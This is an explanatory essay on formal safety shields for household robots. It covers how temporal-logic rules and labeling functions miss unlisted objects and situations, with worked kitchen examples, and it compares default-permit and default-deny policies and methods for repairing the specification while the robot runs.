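# Robot safety shields and the unlisted objects, people and situations of unfamiliar homes

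## What a shield knows about a home

A shield is a program that checks each action a robot chooses before the motors carry it out. It blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a breach of a formal specification, a set of safety rules written in mathematical logic. Shields appeal to roboticists because a learned model, such as a language model that plans chores, now often chooses the robot's actions, and nobody can inspect such a model and certify what it will do next. A shield is small enough to analyse, so a proof about the shield can cover the whole robot, whatever the model proposes. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace the method to reactive systems (software that responds continuously to inputs) and note that researchers have only recently applied it to robots and cars.

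Any such proof applies to the rules as the designers wrote them, and those rules can include only facts the designers listed beforehand. Homes contain many things that nobody listed. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must carry a hot drink without spilling it on a person or an animal, but whose software may have a rule that omits the dog. According to the paper, a passed check shows only that an action satisfied one representation of the requirement, given the evidence the robot had at that moment.

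### Propositions, labels and rules

The items on the list are atomic propositions, which are statements about the world that are either true or false and cannot be broken down into simpler ones. A hypothetical kitchen robot, for example, has four of them.

- `person_near`: a person is within one metre of the robot.
- `holding_knife`: the robot's gripper holds a knife.
- `stove_on`: a burner is on.
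- `at_stairs`: the robot is at the staircase beside the kitchen.

These four are the robot's whole vocabulary. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) uses a teaching example of similar size, with eight propositions for a mobile robot in a small building. They include `kitchen`, `wifi` and `epoxy` (a floor the robot should avoid).

A labeling function connects the vocabulary to the world. Tumova and colleagues write it as L: X → 2^AP, where X is the set of possible states, AP is the vocabulary and 2^AP is the collection of all its subsets. The function assigns each state the subset of propositions that are true there, and every proposition outside the subset counts as false. If the robot is cutting carrots beside a lit burner with nobody else around, the label is {`holding_knife`, `stove_on`}. The colour of the floor and the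 cat under the table do not affect the label. Four propositions have 16 subsets, so the function divides all possible states of the kitchen into at most 16 cells, and the logic works on those cells.

As time passes the labels form a sequence, and a rule in linear temporal logic (LTL) is true or false of the sequence as a whole. LTL takes the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→) and adds operators for time. G φ means that φ holds always, from now on. F φ means that φ holds eventually, X φ that it holds at the next step, and φ U ψ that φ holds until ψ does. The rule "never hold a knife while a person is near" becomes

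`G ¬(holding_knife ∧ person_near)`

and four of the 16 labels break it, namely those that contain both propositions. "If a burner is on, it must eventually go off" becomes `G (stove_on → F ¬stove_on)`.

Shields mostly enforce rules like the one about the knife. Any violation of that rule happens at a definite moment and can't be undone afterwards. Logicians call such a rule a safety property. The burner rule is never broken at a definite moment, because a burner that has been on for a year might still be turned off tomorrow. Designers who want a shield to enforce it usually add a deadline, such as ten minutes, which makes it a safety property.

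### Computing the shield as a game

A program that only refused to step into a forbidden state would often react too late. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues dealt with this by solving a game before the robot runs. They start from the safety rules and an abstraction, a coarse, finite model of how labels can change in response to actions. At each step the environment, treated as an opponent, picks any label the abstraction allows, and then the robot picks an action. The robot loses if play reaches a forbidden state.

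The algorithm works backward from the forbidden states. It marks as dangerous every state from which the environment can force play into a forbidden state on the next move. It then marks every state from which the environment can force play into a dangerous state, and repeats this step until it finds no new ones. The remaining states form the winning region, where the robot always has at least one action that keeps it inside, whatever the environment does. At run time, the shield allows an action if it is certain to keep the robot in the winning region and otherwise substitutes one that is. Koenighofer and colleagues call this a post-shield. A pre-shield gives the planner a list of safe actions in advance and lets it choose among them.

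Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate planning ahead with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither run dry nor overflow. The open valve admits between one and two litres a second, users draw off up to one, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening once the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at full inflow with no outflow could add six. This limit follows from the rules and the abstraction together, without a designer entering it.

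In the kitchen, a great deal depends on the abstraction. Suppose the robot can lay a knife down within the same step in which a person comes near. The shield then lets it hold the knife while it is alone and orders the knife down whenever `person_near` turns true. Now suppose that laying the knife down takes one step longer. Anyone who walks up breaks the rule before the robot can respond, so the backward computation marks every state with a knife in the gripper as dangerous, and the shield never lets the robot pick one up. To get a useful robot back, the designers would have to build in a promise about people, for instance that nobody comes within a metre without first spending a step in the doorway, and they would need a fifth proposition for the doorway. (The example below keeps the quick release and the four propositions.)

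Assumptions of this kind can be wrong. For example, someone may have been sitting behind the counter all along. When the world departs from the abstraction, the construction counts the play as a win for the robot, because the robot only has to play correctly in worlds that fit the model. The proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to that kitchen.

Alshiekh and colleagues also require that a shield interfere as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in the abstraction, that action could lead to a breach. A default-deny policy would instead forbid whatever no rule allows. Some shields use probabilities rather than assuming the worst case. The version that Koenighofer and colleagues describe allows an action if the robot can afterwards keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps at or below a threshold. Designers can use this to model a sensor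 that sometimes fails, for example by giving `person_near` a probability of missing a person. But the model has no such probability for anything that lacks a proposition.

### The closed-world assumption

In database theory, counting unreported facts as false is called the closed-world assumption. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, summed it up as "everything that you don't know to be true may be assumed false". In his example, an airline's database lists the flights that exist, so if it has no entry for flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, a user may conclude that flight 103 does not connect the two cities.

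The alternative is the open-world assumption, under which a missing entry means only that the answer is unknown. Reiter illustrated the drawback with four teachers, three students and a four-entry table of who teaches whom. When asked who does not teach student B, a closed-world system returns the two teachers with no entry for B, while an open-world system returns nobody, because the table contains no negative facts. To get the sensible answer from the open-world system, someone would have to enter the eight negative facts as well, and in most domains negative facts far outnumber positive ones. A robot's designers face the same problem, since software that establishes, for every patch of floor, that nobody is there is much harder to write than software that reports a person when there is one.

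Reiter said the shortcut presumes complete knowledge of the domain, a condition he thought most applications met. Cortés-Calabuig, Denecker and colleagues observe in *On the Local Closed-World Assumption of Data-Sources* that many data sources contain complete information about only part of their subject. A household robot fits that description well, since it has nearly complete information about its own gripper but very patchy information about who is in the room.

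The closed-world assumption can produce a contradiction when knowledge is partial. In Reiter's example, a database records that *a* or *b* has some property, but not which. Neither claim can be proved alone, so both are assumed false, which contradicts the record. A robot using this assumption would reach the same contradiction if its microphones placed a voice either in the pantry or on the stairs.

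In the formal definition of a shield, the labeling function takes the true state of the world as its input, so any proposition missing from the label is false. A physical robot has no access to the true state. It relies on a camera, a detector and code that adds `person_near` to the label when the detector finds a person within a metre. If the detector finds no one, the label lacks `person_near`, and the shield permits whatever it would permit in an empty room, even if someone is there.

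A separate assumption covers things for which the shield has no proposition. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, named it domain closure: the individuals in the database are "all and only the existing individuals". The closed-world assumption supplies the answer "false" to a question about a listed thing, whereas under domain closure no question about an unlisted thing can arise. The kitchen shield contains no statement about waffle irons, not even the false one that there is none on the counter, so for its calculations they do not exist.

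Formal safety systems for household agents make the same two assumptions. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that tracks constraints written in linear temporal logic (LTL) while a language model plans chores, and prunes any action that would break one. A person states the constraints in English, software translates them into formulas over a predefined vocabulary, and a person checks the formulas. The claim that the monitor catches violations in advance assumes that the system can always tell correctly whether each proposition in a formula is true. In the team's simulator tests, on 20 chores with five constraints each, the monitor got the locations and states of objects from the simulator itself.

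Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, use similar logic to evaluate household agents, with propositions such as `OvenOn` and `Nearby(Oven, PaperTowel)`, and they too take the labeling function from the simulation. When they test an agent's plans, they give its model only the objects that a curated safety database lists or that the task changes. Both sets of simulator results are good evidence about reasoning over labels, but not about how often a camera in a real kitchen would produce the right ones. Koenighofer and colleagues say that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly.

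### A toddler, a slicer and a dog

Three invented incidents show how the kitchen shield can permit harm without any fault in its own computation.

The robot is chopping carrots when a toddler crawls up to its base. People are a listed class, but the detector does not label her a person, perhaps because most people in its training images were upright. The label is therefore {`holding_knife`} when it should be {`holding_knife`, `person_near`}. The shield has the right proposition and the right rule, and would have made the robot put the knife down if the detector had recognized her.

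Later the robot carries a mandoline slicer, a board with a fixed blade for slicing vegetables, past someone at the table. `person_near` is true and `holding_knife` is false. Both values are correct, because a mandoline is not a knife, and a flawless detector would produce the same ones. The slicer is hazardous but belongs to no listed class. The designers should have written `holding_sharp_object`, which would catch the slicer but not the pan of hot oil that the robot picks up next. Whether this case differs from the toddler's depends on what the designers meant by "knife". If their manual defines it as any kitchen tool with a blade, the slicer is another missed member of a listed class.

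Suppose a robot starts down the stairs with a laundry basket while the dog is asleep on the third step. `at_stairs` is true, and the detector identifies dogs and staircases without error. The shield still has no proposition for a staircase with something on it and no rule that would use one, so the robot proceeds. Everything in the scene is familiar, but the combination is dangerous and unlisted. Tsai and colleagues give a subtler case. A robot moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of a table, and the pitcher tips over although the arm never came close to it. They recommend that the robot look from another angle or ask, and that it treat unresolved facts as unknown rather than safe. An LTL label can't represent "unknown", because each proposition is either in the set or out of it.

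A better detector would therefore help with the toddler but not with the slicer or the dog. The shield needs new vocabulary for both of those, and a new rule for the dog as well. Designers can add the vocabulary before the robot ships, or it can be added while the robot is running, as in work on open-world mission specification.

### Unlisted, unrecognized, novel, out-of-distribution, hazardous

Each of these five words describes a thing or a scene relative to a different standard, though writers on robot safety often use them interchangeably.

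| Term | Standard of comparison | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted | The shield's vocabulary | A bottle of drain cleaner, which the detector names correctly and no proposition mentions |
| Unrecognized | The classes of the perception system | A garment bag on a door: the camera registers an object, and the classifier declines to put it in any known class |
| Novel | What this robot has met before | A Christmas tree on its first day in the living room |
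| Out-of-distribution | The data on which a model was trained | The usual kitchen, full of steam |
| Hazardous | Possible harm to people, animals or property | A chef's knife, which is listed, recognized and thoroughly familiar |

The categories only partly overlap. The Christmas tree is new to the robot, but its detector may recognize it easily if the training photographs included thousands of them. If the detector mistakes the crawling toddler for a dog, she does not count as unrecognized, because the detector produced a label, and the robot has no sign of the error. A novelty alarm could well go off for the tree, which is harmless where it stands, and not for the drain cleaner, which has been under the sink since before the robot arrived.

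## What the logic implies about unlisted things

A shield's only input about the world is its labels, so something that changes no label cannot change what the shield allows. The drain cleaner under the sink, the mandoline and the dog on the stairs are all examples. This follows from the definition of a shield, so it holds for any camera or planner the robot uses.

### Same labels, same permissions

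In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield keeps an internal state g that tracks its position in the game. When it receives a label l, it allows the actions

`λ(g, l) = {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}`

where δ(g, l, a) is the internal state that would come next and W is the winning region. Take two situations that produce the same labels at every step. The shield starts in the same internal state in both, and with the same state and the same label it allows the same set of actions. If the robot takes the same action in both, δ gives the same next state, and the reasoning repeats. So after any sequence of actions the shield allows exactly the same things in both situations, however much they differ in reality.

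The correctness theorem has the same limit. It shows that the sequence (f(s₀), a₀), (f(s₁), a₁), …, where f is the labeling function, satisfies the specification. The function f removes everything unlisted before the specification applies.

The label is {`person_near`} whether the robot carries a wooden chopping board or the mandoline slicer past someone at the table, so the shield allows the same route at the same speed. The theorem is true in both cases because the robot never held a knife near a person. Similarly, the label is {`at_stairs`} whether or not the dog is on the staircase, and the robot may go down in either case.

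A language model that plans the chores might detect the dog in the camera image and have the robot wait. But safety would then depend on the planner, and the shield was added because nobody can certify the planner. The shield can also make things worse when it overrides the planner. It can substitute any action that stays in the winning region, so if a person walks up, it could have the robot put the knife down on the cushion where the dog sleeps.

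Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields meet the requirement of minimal interference. A shield that kept a robot off the stairs because of an unlisted dog would fail that requirement. Allowing the robot to act near unlisted things is therefore part of what the designers proved, and fixing bugs will not change it.

Newer shields that learn from data have the same property. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates from samples how likely each action is to lead to each state, puts an error margin around the estimates, and computes a shield that works for the worst probabilities inside the margin. The paper proves that the shield admits all safe policies and only those, where "safe" means that an LTL formula over a finite set of propositions holds with at least a chosen probability. At run time the shield receives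 only an abstract state and its own memory, so the same argument applies with abstract states in place of labels. More samples narrow the margins, and agents in the paper's experiments earned more reward with more samples, but extra samples don't add a proposition for the dog.

Some unlisted things do change labels indirectly. If honey on the knife's handle makes it stick to the gripper for a step after the fingers open, `holding_knife` stays true for longer than the abstraction allows. The theorem then no longer applies, as with the person behind the counter. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds the abstraction from training data, and its safety theorem also requires the learned model to be an abstraction of the actual system. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes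 a shield's behaviour after such a violation as undefined.

The honey is still easier to deal with than the dog, because a monitor can flag disagreements between the labels and the abstraction. Georgescu and colleagues do this to repair the specification while the system runs. The monitor would not flag the dog, since {`at_stairs`} is an ordinary label.

### A proposition for whatever is unrecognized

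Designers can't list everything, but they can add one proposition for the remainder. Let `u` be true when something unrecognized is near, that is, an object close to the robot that the classifier declines to name. The new rule is

`G (u → stop)`

or "always, if `u`, then stop".

The rule makes the robot stop for the garment bag on the door, but not for the drain cleaner or the mandoline if the classifier labels them correctly. The designers could widen `u` to cover every object without a proposition of its own, and the robot would then stop for the sleeping dog. It would also stop for every chair and table, so the designers would have to write a second list, of harmless things. If that list included both dogs and staircases, the robot would again fail to stop for the dog on the staircase.

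The robot can always satisfy this safety rule, whatever the environment does. At each step the environment sets `u` before the robot acts, so the robot can stop whenever `u` is true and take any action otherwise. Every state is therefore in the winning region.

That is true of the rule on its own, but it can conflict with other rules. The knife rule makes the robot put the knife down when a person comes near. If the person is carrying an unfamiliar parcel, `u` and `person_near` become true together, and the robot has to both move its arm and keep it still. Georgescu and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a mine pump, which must run when the water is high but stay off when there is methane, because it could ignite the gas. Their specification works only because it assumes that high water and methane never occur together. Nobody can guarantee that a person and an unfamiliar parcel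 will never appear together, so the kitchen designers would have to define `stop` as halting the wheels and any reaching movement, while still letting the arm put things down.

Testing may not reveal this kind of clash. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) ran a simulated navigation robot for 500 episodes under one version of their rules, and the shield found a safe action every time. A formal check of the same rules then showed that situations with no safe action were possible.

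The robot may also have a task, such as `G F at_goal`, which requires it to visit the goal infinitely often. If the robot starts in a different room and the environment makes `u` true at the first step and keeps it true forever, the rule requires the robot to stay still at every step, so it never reaches the goal. No controller can satisfy both the rule and the task in this case, because the robot would have to move to reach the goal.

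Logicians call such a specification unrealizable. The environment's winning plan, which here is just to keep `u` true, is called a counter-strategy. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013) write in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* that in many cases a specification is unrealizable because it lacks an assumption about the environment. Their algorithm analyses the counter-strategy and proposes assumptions that would rule it out.

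*Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control* (2014) gives nearly the same example, in which a robot must visit a region while a sensor reading is false and avoid it while the reading is true. The paper separates deadlock, in which the robot has no safe move left, from livelock, in which it always has a safe move but loops forever without reaching its goal. The robot facing a permanent `u` is in livelock. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields never deadlock, meaning that at least one action is always available, but the only available action may be to stand still.

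The assumption that repairs the example is `G F ¬u`: `u` clears again and again. Designers can write it in GR(1), a form of temporal-logic specification that pairs assumptions about the environment with guarantees by the robot. Georgescu and colleagues chose GR(1) because a computer can derive a controller from it in polynomial time, whereas full LTL takes doubly exponential time. The kitchen version keeps the stopping rule unconditional and lets only the task depend on the assumption:

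`G (u → stop) ∧ (G F ¬u → G F at_goal)`

If the goal is n moves away and each clear step permits one move, the robot arrives after n clear steps, however long it waits between them. The same holds for every later trip, so the task is achievable again. But the assumption sets no deadline, so one clear step a year would satisfy it. The assumption is also too weak if some movement needs several clear steps in a row. If getting through a doorway takes three, the environment can clear `u` for only two steps at a time and keep the robot out forever.

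The garment bag is the larger problem. The robot rolls down the hallway, comes within range of the bag and stops, as the rule requires. Neither the bag nor the robot moves after that, so every later label is the same. Following the rule has therefore made `G F ¬u` false.

A robot that stands beside a garment bag forever satisfies its specification, because an implication with a false premise is true. If the designers put the bag's position into the model, the synthesis algorithm could return a controller that steers the robot to the bag, since this also makes the formula true. Rewriting the rule to let the robot back away would allow it to try another route, if the home has one.

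### Frozen robots in crowds

Roboticists have studied for years a similar failure in robots moving through crowds. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, describe the freezing robot problem, in which the surroundings become so complex that the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. *Frozone* (2020) defines the problem as the case in which the collision-avoidance software calculates that every combination of speed and direction may lead to a collision.

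Trautman and Krause rejected the usual explanation, which was growing uncertainty. When a planner predicts each pedestrian's movements separately, its predictions become less certain the further ahead they go, until the places where somebody might be cover the whole floor. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman 2013) starts by assuming that the planner is given everyone's exact future path. Those paths take up part of a fixed area of floor, and each extra person takes up more of it. The sum of the length and collision penalties for the robot's best path therefore grows without limit as the crowd does. Uncertainty only enlarges the area that people might occupy, so removing it can't cure the problem.

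On this account, the planner lacks a model of people making room. Two friends walking shoulder to shoulder will part for someone coming the other way. A planner that treats their paths as fixed has to send the robot around them, and in one of Trautman's trials the robot hit a wall trying to do this. He tested the idea over 488 runs in a busy dining hall at Caltech. A planner that modelled mutual avoidance did about as well as human remote operators at densities near one person per square metre, while a planner without such a model behaved unsafely more than three times as often. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) still lists uncertainty as one cause, but accepts that perfect prediction would not be enough.

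The robot beside the garment bag, by contrast, is frozen because a rule forbids it to move near something it can't name. The bag's future position is entirely predictable, and there may be plenty of room to pass. Modelling cooperation won't help, since the bag can't move out of the way. Waiting also helps less, because a lunch crowd thins out by mid-afternoon, while the bag hangs there until somebody takes it down.

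An unrecognized thing that moves is harder to handle than either. Trautman's planner predicts that others will cooperate and drops that prediction as evidence builds that someone isn't yielding. That seems reasonable for people queuing for pizza. A toddler on the floor may not yield at all, and if the classifier can't identify her, the robot has no good basis for predicting that she will.

### What stopping costs

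Suppose, for illustration, that a route passes 20 objects and the classifier recognizes each with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The route is clear with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the robot fails on nearly two trips in three. For the route to be clear 90% of the time, the designers would need to cut the rate of unrecognized objects to about 0.5%.

How often the robot gets through depends on whether recognition failures are independent. If each object's failures are independent from day to day, the robot gets through on about 36 days in 100. But a garment bag that the classifier can't identify on Monday will probably be unrecognizable on Tuesday too. If the failures belong permanently to the objects, the robot always gets through in about 36 homes in 100 and never does in the other 64. Shared causes make the route clear more often. If a failed hallway bulb makes all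 20 objects unrecognizable together on 5% of days, the route is clear on the other 95%.

Kim and colleagues measured the trade-off between blocking actions and finishing the task, but for collisions rather than unrecognized objects. Their simulated robot has to reach a target among randomly placed obstacles, using a lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances). The table compares a fully trained agent with the same agent without its lidar readings. The shield could read the lidar in both cases.

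| Shield | Trained agent: reached target / collided | Agent without lidar: reached target / collided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% / 3% | 22% / 78% |
| Collision rules | 87% / 0% | 40% / 0% |
| Collision and loop rules | 90% / 0% | 47% / 1% |
| Both, with closest safe action | 92% / 0% | 69% / 1% |

Blocking did not hurt the trained agent's performance, because the agent seldom proposed anything the shield had to block. For the agent without lidar, the collision rules turned crashes into timeouts, and it failed to reach the target in 60% of its runs. Kim and colleagues describe the robot as oscillating in front of obstacles. They recovered much of the lost performance with a rule against repeating the same action in the same place within a certain time, and with an optimizer that picks the safe action nearest to the one the agent proposed. They attribute the remaining 1% of collisions to gaps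 between the lidar beams.

These numbers are encouraging for a robot with a good planner and a shield that works from distances, but they probably don't carry over to `G (u → stop)`. The loop rule pushes the robot to try another safe action, and the collision rules leave it many to choose from. The stopping rule permits only stopping. If the kitchen robot also had a loop rule, it couldn't keep stopping in the same place, so it would have no permitted action beside the garment bag.

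### Permit or deny by default

A shield with minimal interference follows a default-permit policy, under which the robot may act near unlisted or unrecognized things unless a rule forbids it. The stopping rule is a form of default-deny, at least for things the perception system flags.

The main argument for permitting is that most unrecognized things in a home are only obstacles, such as garment bags, half-built toys and new lamps, and the robot just needs to avoid bumping into them. Stopping can also hurt people. Someone can trip over a robot standing in a dark hallway, or go without medicine that the robot never delivers. People who have to rescue the robot several times a week will also look for a way to turn off the rule that stops it.

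Defenders of denial can reply that a needless stop is a much smaller mistake than allowing a serious injury. If we assume, again with an invented figure, that the injury is 10,000 times as bad, stopping is better whenever more than one encounter in 10,000 would otherwise end in such an injury. A designer would need to know that probability to decide, and it is hard to see how anyone would get it for things that nobody listed.

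The argument for denying anything unlisted is that hazards can't be listed completely, whereas a designer can write down and test what a robot is allowed to do. An omission from the list of permissions then makes the robot stop, rather than cause harm as a missing hazard would. This is a real advantage, but it relies on the same perception system. If the detector mistakes the crawling toddler for a dog, and the list permits the robot to work near dogs, denial doesn't protect her. Permitted things can also be dangerous in combination. Denial also needs a safe action to fall back on, and Kim and colleagues point out that one isn't always available. A robot halfway down the stairs with a laundry basket, or holding a pan of oil over a lit burner, doesn't become safe by stopping.

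It seems better to choose the default separately for each kind of action. Rolling slowly past an unknown object does little harm if it goes wrong, so it is reasonable to permit it by default. Grasping the object, or carrying something hot or sharp past it, can do much more harm, and denying these actions restricts the robot less because it does them less often. Some collision-avoidance systems already deny all entry into space that the sensors have not yet explored.

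### Responses short of stopping

Between carrying on and stopping there are milder responses, and each needs different knowledge.

Slowing down requires the least information, because the robot has to know how far away the object is and how well its own brakes work, but not what the object is. Braking distance is v²/2b for speed v and deceleration b, so with a deceleration of one metre per second squared, the robot needs 50 centimetres to stop from one metre per second and 12.5 centimetres from half that speed. A rule `G (u → slow)` also leaves the task achievable without assuming that `u` ever becomes false, since the robot can still reach its destination while moving slowly.

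Even a robot's braking may be uncertain, for example on a wet floor. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for a simulated train whose response to its controls is unknown. The train's shield starts from cautious bounds and permits more as measurements tighten them, and the method requires that new knowledge never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. This works because the engineers named the unknown quantity beforehand, but they could not have written a bound for a hazard they had not thought of.

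Keeping a distance from an object requires its position, its full extent, including any part out of view, and some idea of how far it could move or do harm. Keeping the arm away from the pitcher did not help when the lamp cord was caught around the pitcher's handle. Too large a distance can also make the robot freeze again. If a hallway is one metre wide, the robot is 50 centimetres wide and a bag sticks out 20, at most 30 centimetres remain between the robot and the bag, so a 50-centimetre rule would stop the robot where a 25-centimetre rule would let it pass.

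To avoid unwanted contact, the robot has to distinguish it from the contact its work requires, such as wheels on a rug or a gripper on a door handle. It must also detect where one object ends and the next begins. A rule against grasping anything unrecognized would have prevented the robot from grasping the mandoline, provided the classifier had not matched it to a known object.

Asking a person requires the most. Somebody has to be at home, awake and able to judge, and the robot needs a way to indicate a thing it has no name for and to turn the answer into a label. If "that's just a garment bag, go ahead" doesn't change any proposition, `u` will be true again tomorrow. Asking someone to move is simpler. The robot in *L2B* (2020) speaks to pedestrians so that they clear a path, which requires only that they hear it and are willing to step aside.

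For a stationary object such as a bag, the robot can also make `G F ¬u` true by asking a person to take it away. The designers then have to assume that someone will come whenever the robot calls.

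## Changing the specification while the robot runs

If somebody takes the garment bag away, the robot can carry on, but the next garment bag will stop it again because the robot's vocabulary hasn't changed. A more lasting remedy is to change the specification after the robot has been placed in the home. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this and have tested them mostly by computing controllers and running them in simulators.

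Maniatopoulos, Blair and colleagues (2014), in *Open-world mission specification for reactive robots*, noted that most methods for deriving a robot's controller from a written mission rely on the closed-world assumption. They set out to specify missions for worlds where new objects and places turn up, and to update those missions automatically. Their demonstration used a robotic courier that could receive letters addressed to new recipients.

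Updating the specification is relatively easy for a courier robot because the envelope carries the new recipient's name and the task is much the same for every recipient, so the update can copy an existing pattern. If the update fails, a letter goes undelivered. A home robot may encounter a mandoline slicer, which has no label grouping it with knives, and a failed update could leave someone with a deep cut.

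### What a new proposition needs

Suppose the designers want to add `holding_slicer` to the kitchen robot's four propositions. They need four things.

1. **A sensor test that sets it.** A touch sensor can register that the gripper has closed on something, but only a detector with a class for slicers can tell that the something is a slicer. Some detectors accept new class names in words while they run.
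2. **A model of how it can change.** The abstraction must include which actions make the proposition true and how long the robot needs to make it false again. If the robot can lay the slicer down within one step, the slicer behaves like the knife. If it needs two steps, because the board only fits on a clear stretch of counter, the shield will never let the robot pick it up.
3. **A rule that mentions it.** Here that is `G ¬(holding_slicer ∧ person_near)`.
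4. **A recomputed shield.** Five propositions give 32 labels instead of 16, and 12 of the 32 break either the knife rule or the slicer rule. The algorithm has to work backward from all of them again.

If any one of these is missing, the rest are useless or worse. With a rule but no sensor test, the proposition never enters a label, so it counts as false, and the rule counts as satisfied even when the robot carries the slicer past someone. With a test but no rule, the labels distinguish more situations, but the shield still permits the same actions. Without a model, the computation has to allow for a slicer appearing in the gripper just as a person comes near, which no shield can prevent.

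The robot may well be holding the slicer beside someone when the new rule arrives. It is then already breaking the rule, so its current state lies outside the new winning region and the new shield has no safe action available.

### Switching among prepared requirements

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) describes how to save time on the fourth item by preparing parts of the shield in advance. The designers supply a finite set of basic requirements, each of the form "never leave this set of safe states". Any combination of them may apply at run time, so n requirements give 2ⁿ possible specifications. The coarsest version of the team's test has 400 requirements, which give 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations, too many to compute a shield for each. The team instead computes one shield per requirement and combines the relevant ones while the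 robot moves.

In each state x, the combined shield starts with the actions that all the relevant shields allow:

`C(x) = C₁(x) ∩ C₂(x) ∩ …`

The intersection may be empty. If the shield for one obstacle allows only a left turn and the shield for another allows only a right turn, the robot has no allowed move. The algorithm deletes such states, then every action that could lead to a deleted state, and repeats until nothing changes. This is the usual backward computation, but it starts with far fewer actions, so it finishes sooner. Corsi and colleagues prove that, for a given abstraction, it produces the same shield as computing from scratch.

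In the team's simulations, a vehicle drives through unfamiliar territory, and its shield has information only about a small square around it. A grid divides the square into cells, and each basic requirement is to stay out of one cell. Some set of cells covers any object that comes into view, so the shield would keep a robot away from a garment bag, a Christmas tree or a half-built toy without anyone having named them. This works because positions are easier to list completely than kinds of harm. The method would steer the robot around a slicer lying on the floor, but it has no requirement about a slicer in the robot's gripper.

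Corsi and colleagues also deal with the timing problem, at least for obstacles. They surround the visible square with an artificial fence, so the shield treats everything out of view as unsafe. A new shield takes over only if it can keep the vehicle safe starting from the vehicle's current position. Until then, the old shield stays in force. It remains valid because it keeps the vehicle inside the square it was computed for, where the obstacles haven't moved. The proof requires every obstacle to be stationary, so it doesn't cover a pet that starts moving.

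Preparation took about 3 to 19 minutes on a personal computer, depending on how fine the grid was. Across 70 random navigation problems, combining the shields took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, and was up to five times faster than recomputing. The shields kept the vehicle safe in every run, as the proof guarantees, though it sometimes got stuck. Combining them can still be slow relative to the vehicle's time step of a tenth of a second. A one-second computation would last ten time steps, during which a physical robot would have to stand still or drive on under the old shield.

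The designers decide before deployment what can change, as with the train shield by Feng and colleagues. They could prepare a requirement for slicers and switch it on when needed, but slicers would then be listed objects.

### Repairing a broken assumption

The adaptive shield by Georgescu and colleagues responds to events that its designers had ruled out. It works in four stages. The mine pump example, which assumes that high water and methane never occur together, illustrates them.

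1. A program called the environment checker compares each observation with the assumptions. When high water and methane occur together, it raises a flag, and the agent pauses.
2. A learner weakens the assumptions until they permit what has just happened. It uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical formulas consistent with given examples. In this case it can simply drop the assumption.
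3. A synthesis tool checks whether the robot can still obey all its rules. It can't, because the pump would have to be on and off at once, and the tool returns a counter-strategy that shows this.
4. The learner weakens the rules until the counter-strategy no longer defeats them. `G (highwater → X pump)` becomes `G (highwater ∧ ¬methane → X pump)`, and the tool computes a new shield.

In the fourth stage, Georgescu and colleagues weaken the water rule because they consider pumping in methane the greater danger. Allowing the pump to run in methane would also have removed the conflict, so the logic does not determine which rule to weaken. In a kitchen, the knife rule might conflict in the same way with the rule to stop near unrecognized things, and somebody would have to rank them.

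The team trained agents in a simulated mine where the assumption held, then tested them in one where it sometimes failed. The reward combines penalties for pumping and for high water, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Obeyed the rules in training | Obeyed them after the change | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | 100% | 0% | −821 |
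| Fixed controller, repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learning agent, no shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Learning agent, fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent, adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |

The agent always obeyed the rules with the adaptive shield and never did without it, and the shield reduced reward only slightly. These are the repaired rules, because no controller can satisfy the original two when both conditions hold. The fixed shield in the table allows any action whenever no action satisfies both rules.

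The second test was Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. The specification assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but the team changed the game so that it fell by two once the oxygen level reached 48. A shield that kept the original specification failed. The adaptive shield never let the oxygen run out, but it gave up rescuing divers at depths the submarine could no longer reach safely. It logged the broken assumption and the abandoned goals. Agents with this shield scored an average of 59 in the changed game, compared with 76 for agents whose shield had the repaired specification from the start.

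These results are good for cases in which a listed quantity behaves in an unlisted way, such as the honey on the knife. The garment bag is a different kind of case, although the robot beside it also depends on a false assumption. That assumption is `G F ¬u`, where `u` means that something unrecognized is near. It requires only that `u` always clears eventually, so no finite wait can prove it false. The mine pump has an assumption of this type too, that methane repeatedly clears for two steps in a row. Georgescu and colleagues suggest that the checker could issue a warning after a long wait, but this would not start a repair.

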